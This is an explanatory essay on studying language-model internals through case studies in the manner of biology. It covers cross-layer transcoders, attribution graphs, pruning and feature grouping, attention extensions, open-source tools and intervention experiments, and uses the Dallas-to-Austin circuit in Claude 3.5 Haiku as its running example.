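# Case Studies of Language Model Internals: The "Biology" of Large Language Models as a Research Method

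## Why some researchers study language models as biologists study organisms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to the words so far. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but nobody writes the steps the trained model uses to reach an answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a blog post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a model learns its own strategies from data and that its developers cannot read them when training ends. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to read them by looking inside the trained model for the parts that carry out these strategies and the connections between those parts.

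Since March 2025, some researchers have studied the internals of language models through case studies. A case study describes the internal steps by which one model produces one behaviour, usually on one prompt (the text that a user supplies) or a few. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as finishing a rhyme or adding two numbers, trace the steps behind it and add the result to a growing catalogue. Many of them compare this work with biology. The comparison influences what they count as a finding, and it raises an old question in biology about how much one can learn about a kind of organism by studying one specimen closely.

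### The parts of a language model

Software first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special characters such as a line break, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The models in these studies are transformers, which pass the lists through a stack of layers that each revise the numbers. After the final layer, the model converts the list for the last token into a probability for every token that could come next.

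A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons, each of which can be more or less active. In the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, the next word depends on "Dallas", but the model has to produce it from the position of "is". Attention layers must therefore carry something about Dallas forward before the MLP layers at that position can use it.

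A single neuron often responds to several different things, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Researchers therefore prefer to work with features. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "say a number ending in 5". Olah and colleagues treated a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so a feature can involve many neurons, each of which can also belong to many other features.

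Researchers usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three concepts can share it if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −½, so a rule that ignores negative values identifies the concept correctly. When two are active together, each of their readings drops to ½, and when all three are active, the readings cancel to zero. The scheme works only when concepts seldom occur together, which is why *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* ties superposition to sparse features, which are features that are rarely active.

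Real networks can represent far more features than a plane can, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Olah and colleagues found an example of features sharing neurons in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

A circuit is a set of features or other model parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour the answer "Austin". The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), replaces the MLP layers with a more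 readable network and traces how that network's features affect one another and the output for a single prompt.

### The comparison with living things

Lindsey and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. They open their paper by comparing their difficulties with those of biologists. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate organisms. Similarly, people design simple training algorithms, but the mechanisms that training produces appear to be complex. Researchers who understand the training algorithm therefore still have to look inside the model to learn how it works, just as a biologist who understands natural selection perfectly still has to cut open a frog to learn how its heart works.

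The analogy is weaker as a reason to expect findings about one model to apply to another. Biologists can learn about human hearts from mouse hearts because both species inherited their hearts from a common ancestor. Two models that different companies train from scratch have no such ancestor. They may have similar designs and overlapping training data, which could lead them to develop similar mechanisms, but researchers have to test whether this happens.

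Lindsey and colleagues also liken their tools to the microscope, which let scientists see cells for the first time. In this analogy, features are the cells, and a map of the connections between features resembles the wiring diagrams that neuroscientists make of brains. They add that the notion of a feature, unlike biologists' clear notion of a cell, "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. I think this qualification is more serious than its place in a side note suggests.

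A language model's features are harder to delimit than cells, whose membranes let observers agree on where they end. Researchers train a separate network to find features, and it may divide one concept among several of them, a problem known as feature splitting.

Lindsey and colleagues also expect description to come before theory in interpretability, as it often did in biology. They call interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions" and want to look at a model with as few assumptions as possible, because a researcher who tests only the mechanisms she thought of beforehand will miss any others. They say the cases revealed things they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgment is subjective, since they neither registered predictions in advance nor ran a blinded comparison.

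Lindsey and colleagues ask readers to judge their method as people judge a microscope, by the discoveries made with it. This risks circularity, because discoveries are evidence for an instrument only if someone can check them by other means. Their main check is to intervene on the original model and observe its answers. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", a result anyone can read without the instrument.

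*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents its cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates at least once but not how often. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases from among these successes and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". They suspect that similar mechanisms are at work beyond these examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

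### Earlier versions of the idea

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, made the same comparison for image-recognition networks five years earlier. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked what would come of spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and connections. They called the result a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". They modelled their three main claims on those Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weighted connections join features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They labelled all three speculative and noted that one of Schwann's claims was badly wrong.

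Olah and colleagues' best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. When the team rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. They could see from the connection weights how simpler curve detectors feed more elaborate ones. They then set the weights by hand based on that understanding, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. The team wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, as claims in a natural science are. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

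When researchers moved from image models to language models, they began studying far more capable systems, but their findings became somewhat less general. The weights of InceptionV1 stay the same for every image, so an algorithm read from them describes the network in general. A language-model case study centres on an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on a single prompt.

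Even for image networks, there was little evidence for universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several architectures, including AlexNet and VGG19, but described their evidence as anecdotal. They argued that universality matters for how networks should be studied. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, it might make little sense to study cells in general, and biologists might study only a few important species. OpenAI's tool Microscope offered visualisations of nine much-studied vision models, which the company compared with the "model organisms" of biology.

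*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, published by Olah and Jermyn in March 2024, addressed whether close description of examples can be rigorous. It argued that young sciences depend on such description. For example, people had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Statistics can mislead when nobody yet knows what they measure. The four data sets of Anscombe's quartet share a mean, a standard deviation and a correlation, but look very different on a graph. Olah and Jermyn also described a training technique from their own group that looked promising by its summary statistics until someone inspected the features it produced.

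To separate real qualitative findings from imagined ones, they proposed looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so intricate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells pass this test, and would do so even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out. The argument in effect defends selective reporting, and it could also apply to the case studies of 2025 if they passed the same test.

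Attribution graphs probably do not fully meet this standard. Olah and Jermyn warn that apparent structure can come from something other than the network being studied. For example, saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, but some look richly structured mostly because the original image was. An attribution graph also gets structure from the prompt, from the substitute network, and from researchers, who prune the graph and group its features by hand. A tidy graph is therefore weaker evidence than a drawing of cells, and researchers need to support it with experiments on the original model.

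### How far the framing has spread

The use of biological terms for language models has spread well beyond Anthropic. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared them to a tomato plant, which a person can sow, water and weed around without any idea of how it works. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review ran a long article on researchers who treat models as living things. Josh Batson of Anthropic, another co-author of the 2025 paper, told the magazine that the work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics, according to Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*.

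In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey repeats Batson's description of models as grown rather than built. He also recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that a model used different mechanisms for the statements "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", though one might expect it to check both against a single store of facts. Both press accounts stretch the comparison to cover methods that have little to do with circuits, such as reading the notes a model writes while working on a problem, so that in the press, at least, "biology" has come to mean a general attitude of observing first.

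*Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the mainstream approach is to dissect models into small components, much as a biologist maps the pathways of a cell, and recommends a physicist's perspective as a complement. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) are more sceptical. In *Reify This*, they argue that efforts to make AI interpretable rest on reification, the mistake of treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete realities.

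Talk of cells and organisms clearly encourages that mistake. The California experiment partly answers the concern, because changing the features changed the answer as predicted, and a mere artefact of the analysis should not have that effect. But a feature can affect the answer without being a natural part of the model, so the experiment doesn't settle whether "Texas" is a unit of the model or a convenient way for people to divide it up.

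### Describing an individual and finding general laws

Personality researchers have long distinguished idiographic research, which characterises an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies the distinction to language models. He treats a model instance as the individual and defines it by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so changing any of the three yields a different individual. He allows in a footnote that one could add further variables, such as the prompt. That addition matters a great deal for case studies, which observe one model instance on one prompt. A general law would have to hold for other prompts in the same model and then for other models.

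Interpretability could be idiographic, meaning that it describes individual cases without seeking general laws. Trott accepts that for someone who wants only to map one model, the work is complete when the map is. He doubts that the field sees itself this way, and he cites *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features that researchers could use across models. If universality turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Trott also argues that even if automated tools could soon map each new model on demand, researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of the vast number of descriptions.

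Language models are harder to sample well than people, and the human sciences have not sampled people especially well either. Trott notes that cognitive science has long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, and existing models reflect the research and commercial interests of the people who built them. It is also unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit, and Trott proposes several criteria for deciding.

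### Four claims about a mechanism

A case study can serve as evidence for claims of very different strength. The Dallas circuit can illustrate them.

1. *The mechanism operates on this prompt.* When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas, its computation runs by way of Texas. An existence proof is enough here. The claim can still be false, because the substitute network may take steps that the original model does not, and it can be incomplete: Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin beside the longer one.

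2. *The mechanism is common in this model.* Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate step of this kind on most questions that call for one. A few successes that researchers picked for their interest cannot establish this. It takes a set of prompts that someone fixed beforehand, with the failures counted.

3. *The mechanism occurs in other models.* Lindsey and colleagues place this among their open questions, and ask how universal the mechanisms are and how they change as models grow.

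4. *Knowledge of the mechanism helps people to judge or improve the safety of a model.* Lindsey and colleagues see a path to safety audits but warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are. If the methods found no problem in a model, they write, that would justify only a very modest reduction in the suspicion that it is dangerous, since they might well have missed the problem. This claim does not strictly require that other models share the mechanism. A circuit that governs refusals in one widely used model would matter to the safety of that model even if no other model had it, though researchers would have to begin again with its successor.

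## How an attribution-graph case study is made

Most nodes in an attribution graph are active features, and the edges show how much each feature contributes to another feature or to the output. To make such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train a network of features to imitate the model's MLP layers. They substitute this network for those layers on a single prompt, calculate how strongly each feature affects the others, and discard whatever has little effect on the output. Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand. The prompt about Dallas (*Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*) is simple enough to follow through all these stages.

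### Training the transcoder

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers contributed. MLP layers are hard to trace through because their neurons are polysemantic, meaning a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and because each neuron applies a nonlinear function.

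A transcoder is a separate network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder also finds features, but it represents the model's activity at one point rather than imitating a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which can make the resulting circuits too large to handle. With a transcoder, researchers can leave individual neurons out of the circuit.

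Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for one token position. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ turns it into one score per feature, the feature's preactivation. The JumpReLU function sets any score below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. A "Texas" feature, for instance, stays at exactly zero on most text. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

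$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the numbers that each feature at layer $\ell'$ adds to the output of layer $\ell$ when active. The sum runs over layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder matrices to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

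The first term measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is from the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, over all $L$ layers. The second penalizes activity over the $N$ features in each layer. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off near 1, so each clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty however strong its activation, and the total approximates a count of active features. The factor $\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the combined length of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to match, with no gain in sparsity. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the tanh levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for fewer active features.

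Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features, counted across all layers, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on about 16 billion tokens of text. On average, 235 features are active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

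The cross-layer design needs many more decoder weights than a separate transcoder for each layer, but it gives shorter graphs. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, perhaps to keep it from fading as the residual stream grows. On the analogy *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the chain if the original model does work through one.

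### Replacing the MLP layers for one prompt

The simplest way to use a trained transcoder is to run the model with every MLP output replaced with the transcoder's reconstruction. Small errors then build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest transcoder for that model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of these prompts.

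For a case study they therefore build a *local* replacement model, which applies to one prompt. They run the original model on the Dallas prompt and record what happens inside it. They then put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and make two further changes, which Ameisen and colleagues specify as follows:

- At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This difference becomes an error node in the graph.
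- They fix the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, at the values recorded in the original run.

*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the local model passes information to the transcoder but preserves the original MLP outputs. On the Dallas prompt, the local model therefore assigns each token the same probability as the original model.

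That agreement follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. A large error node can make up for a transcoder that has missed the main step. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and can depart from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the two models' responses match when someone perturbs them, and only experiments can measure it.

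### Measuring the effect of one feature on another

The method fixes these quantities so that one feature's effect on another is linear. If a "Dallas" feature becomes twice as active, its direct contribution to a "Texas" feature should double.

In an ordinary transformer, the direct paths between features are nonlinear, partly because of attention. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight and copies in a transformed version of the information there, in proportion to that weight. These weights, called the attention pattern, depend on the residual stream at both positions, so a stronger "Dallas" feature could change both the information that the head copies and how much attention "Dallas" receives. When researchers freeze the pattern, the weights become constants and the head simply multiplies its input by a fixed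 matrix. Freezing the rescaling numbers removes another nonlinearity in the same way. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP neurons, so nothing nonlinear remains on a direct path between two features.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

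The source has activation $a_s$ and sits at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$. The target sits at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ (a Jacobian) describes how a change at the source's position reaches the target's position when everything nonlinear is frozen. It adds up all the routes between them. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the head's matrix. The sum over $\ell$ includes everything the source writes before the target reads.

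An invented calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. A "Dallas" feature has activation 3 at the token "Dallas", and it writes the vector (1.2, 0.4) at one layer and (0.8, 0.6) at the next. Together these make (2.0, 1.0). One attention head then copies this to the position of "is" with a frozen attention weight of 0.4 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so (0.8, 0.4) arrives. A "Texas" feature there has the encoder vector (1.5, 0.5). Then

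$$w_{s \to t} = 0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.4, \qquad A_{s \to t} = 3 \times 1.4 = 4.2$$

The preactivation of any feature is the sum of its incoming edges. If the invented "Texas" feature receives 4.2 from "Dallas", 0.9 from a "state" feature and −0.6 from an error node, the total is 4.5. This is above the threshold of 2, so the feature is active. Without "Dallas" the total would be 0.3, and the feature would be inactive. Contributions in these graphs add linearly only until JumpReLU applies the threshold, which determines whether the target feature is active.

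### Pruning the graph

A complete graph has four kinds of node. Error nodes and the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which are the lists of numbers that first enter the model, provide input. Active features lie between these inputs and the output nodes, which are the candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

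To find the important ones, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output through every path, however indirect. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that those entering any node add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting table of edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

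In the formula, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\hat{A}$ contains direct effects, $\hat{A}^2$ contains two-step paths such as Dallas → Texas → "Austin", and higher powers contain longer paths. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that makes "Austin" less likely can be kept as easily as one that makes it more likely.

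Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects how complicated the model's computation appears. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the usual 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

### Labelling features and grouping them by hand

A feature in the pruned graph is at first only an index number. To find out what it represents, researchers look at passages from public text collections that activate it strongly or weakly, and at the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features near the input and the output are usually the easiest to label. One that responds to "digital" and "digitize" and little else clearly detects a word. Others activate just before a certain kind of word and raise its probability, so researchers call them "say" features. The Dallas graph has some labeled "say a capital" and others labeled "say Austin". Features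 in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from software-generated labels, but found human labels more reliable.

Many features in a graph have nearly the same role. One Texas feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with Texas matters on this prompt, so the researchers merge it with other Texas features into a supernode. They want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

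Supernodes are needed because a single feature often covers only part of a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A label such as "Texas" or "say a capital" is thus partly the researchers' creation. To limit wishful grouping, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before they measured the results of any intervention.

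Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, someone with practice can pick out the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer. A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The group considers its interactive viewer one of its most important advances on earlier work.

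### The Dallas graph and the experiments on it

The finished diagram shows two paths of computation that meet. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which promote the "say a capital" features. "Dallas" activates the Texas features. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features promote "say Austin", and each of these two groups also raises the probability of "Austin" directly.

The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" runs beside these. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model takes two steps or has memorised an association from similar sentences in its training data, and they conclude that it does both. They also found a feature in the late layers that lowers the probability of "Austin" just when it is the likely next word. They suspect the feature regulates the model's confidence but don't know its exact role.

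The researchers tested the diagram on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced activity in the Texas and "say Austin" features, while the "say a capital" features stayed about the same. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced activity in the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. We would expect these results if the model works out the state and the request for a capital separately.

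The answers also changed in sensible ways. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the model name the capitals of other states, as though it still represented the kind of answer required but no longer represented the correct state. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

For the swap that made the model answer "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues first made a second graph, for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had California features where the first graph had Texas features, and the researchers activated those California features on the Dallas prompt. Because the prompt still contained "Dallas", with its direct route to "Austin", the swap had to make the route through the state strong enough to outweigh the direct one.

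Comparing the two routes in the model's normal operation is harder. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting features to zero is often not enough to change an answer, so they have to push them to negative values, and that they often activate newly added features well above their usual level. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places other than U.S. states, they sometimes had to activate them even more strongly. The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but it does not show how much of the normal preference for "Austin" depends on that representation and how much comes from the shortcut.

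### What the graph leaves out when attention is frozen

The graph records how much information the attention heads carry from "Dallas" to the position of "is", but not why the heads drew on "Dallas" rather than another word. In the invented calculation above, an attention weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would have left the "Texas" feature below its threshold, but the graph would not show why the weight had one value and not the other. For the same reason, a word can affect the model's output and hardly appear in the graph. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym in *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with "DAG", the graph showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns.

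The omission matters little on the Dallas prompt, where the interesting step is the one from city to state, but it matters more when the model has to produce an opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*) with "grand", meaning "big". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not show why one leads to the other. The researchers suspected that certain attention heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They could not confirm this from the graph, which adds together the contributions of all heads, and they could not explain how such heads would detect that this prompt calls for an opposite.

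Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When the model picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, the original graph traces the answer back to the letter "B" in the prompt. That is true but doesn't explain why the model chose B, since the letters of the wrong options are in the prompt too.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025 to cover the missing step. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between two positions is a product of the residual streams there:

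$$\text{score} = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

The query position $q$ is the one that looks back, the key position $k$ is the one it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If features describe both residual streams, the product splits into a sum with one term for each pair of features:

$$a_i\, a_j\; \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. Further terms cover a constant and what the features don't capture. Researchers can sort the pairs by size to see which combinations made the head attend. Kamath and colleagues call these QK attributions.

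They also needed to know which head was responsible for each edge. Between two features many layers apart, information can pass through a great many sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore gave up transcoders for this purpose and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The share of an edge that belongs to a head $h$ is then

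$$\alpha_h\; a_s\, a_t\; \mathbf{v}_t^{\top} M_h\, \mathbf{v}_s$$

where $s$ and $t$ mark the source and target features, $M_h$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight that the target's position gives to the source's position. The price of this change is that the MLP layers are back in the calculation with all their nonlinearity. Attributions through them are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt.

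Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt with this method and found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from small to large. These heads' scores depended on "opposite" features at the query position and "adjective" features at the key position. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to say "grand" and began to produce words such as "peu" and "faible" ("little" and "weak"). Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. These results fit the suspicion of four months earlier fairly well, though the researchers think the model mixes at least two mechanisms here.

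On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the correct option. The researchers could change the model's choice by inhibiting the feature on that option and adding it to a wrong one.

The extension still leaves gaps. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation of why a head attended to one word has to include why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can find such reasons by inspection, but not automatically. Heads also substitute for one another. In one experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the answer, and they suspect that later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

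### Tools for making graphs of open models

People outside Anthropic cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the company has not published the model's weights. They can make graphs of models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for this on 29 May 2025, which later papers call circuit-tracer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it while in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate, label and share graphs for their own prompts. The library also lets users change a feature's activation and see how this affects the output. Anthropic's first examples included multi-step reasoning in two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

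These tools need an already trained transcoder, and Anthropic did not release its training software. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) independently trained transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and for a set of small multilingual models they had built. They largely followed the recipe of Ameisen and colleagues but added a third loss term to discourage "dead" features, which never become active. They made the graphs with circuit-tracer and released their models and transcoders.

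In March 2026 several of the same researchers published a general training library, CLT-Forge, which they demonstrated on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026). For the Llama model they trained 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, a little over a million in total, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Storage was also a problem, because the model's recorded activity would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression, which reduced it to about 4. CLT-Forge passes the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer, which calculates the graph, and has its own viewer for labelling and grouping features.

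These projects use about a thirtieth as many features as the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and study far smaller models, but an academic group can afford them. One of Draye and colleagues' graphs is for GPT-2 on the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, so the graph cannot show why the model's heads attend where they do. Draye and colleagues name this as the next thing to add.

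## What tests a case study and what can mislead it

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. Some agreement between the graph and the original model is almost automatic, so how much an experiment supports the hypothesis depends on whether the result could have been different.

### Which results could have contradicted the graph

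A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to switch off. Subtracting the feature's contribution at every layer as the model runs can remove the same effect twice, because what the feature writes at layer 2 may help cause the MLP output at layer 3. The excess could grow over many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching. They choose a layer, say layer 5, and calculate what each MLP output up to that layer would be if the feature had a different activation and nothing else changed. They hold the outputs at those values and let the original MLP layers run from layer 6 on. They also keep the attention patterns from the unaltered run.

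This procedure makes some results inevitable. In the previous section's invented calculation, a "Dallas" feature contributes 4.2 to a "Texas" feature whose total is 4.5. If researchers reverse the sign of the "Dallas" activation, the contribution becomes −4.2, the total falls to −3.9 and the "Texas" feature switches off. This must happen as long as the "Texas" feature reads from a layer inside the held range, because the graph and the experiment are based on the same sum, with the same transcoder vectors and frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects.

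The informative results are those further along the chain. Suppose a graph shows that "Dallas" excites "Texas", which excites "say Austin", which makes the word "Austin" more likely. When researchers inhibit "Dallas", "Texas" falls automatically, so the test is whether "say Austin" and the probability of "Austin" fall too. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways the prediction can fail beyond the held layers. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an effect that passes through several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model, a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness.

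"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats changes in the model's answers as its most important evidence. Anyone can read an answer without first deciding what a feature means, and holding the early layers fixed does not determine the answer. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the fall in the Texas features may have been largely automatic, but the switch from "Austin" to other state capitals was not. Changes in the answer are more informative for some features than for others. A "say Austin" feature directly raises the probability of "Austin", so it would be surprising if suppressing it had no effect.

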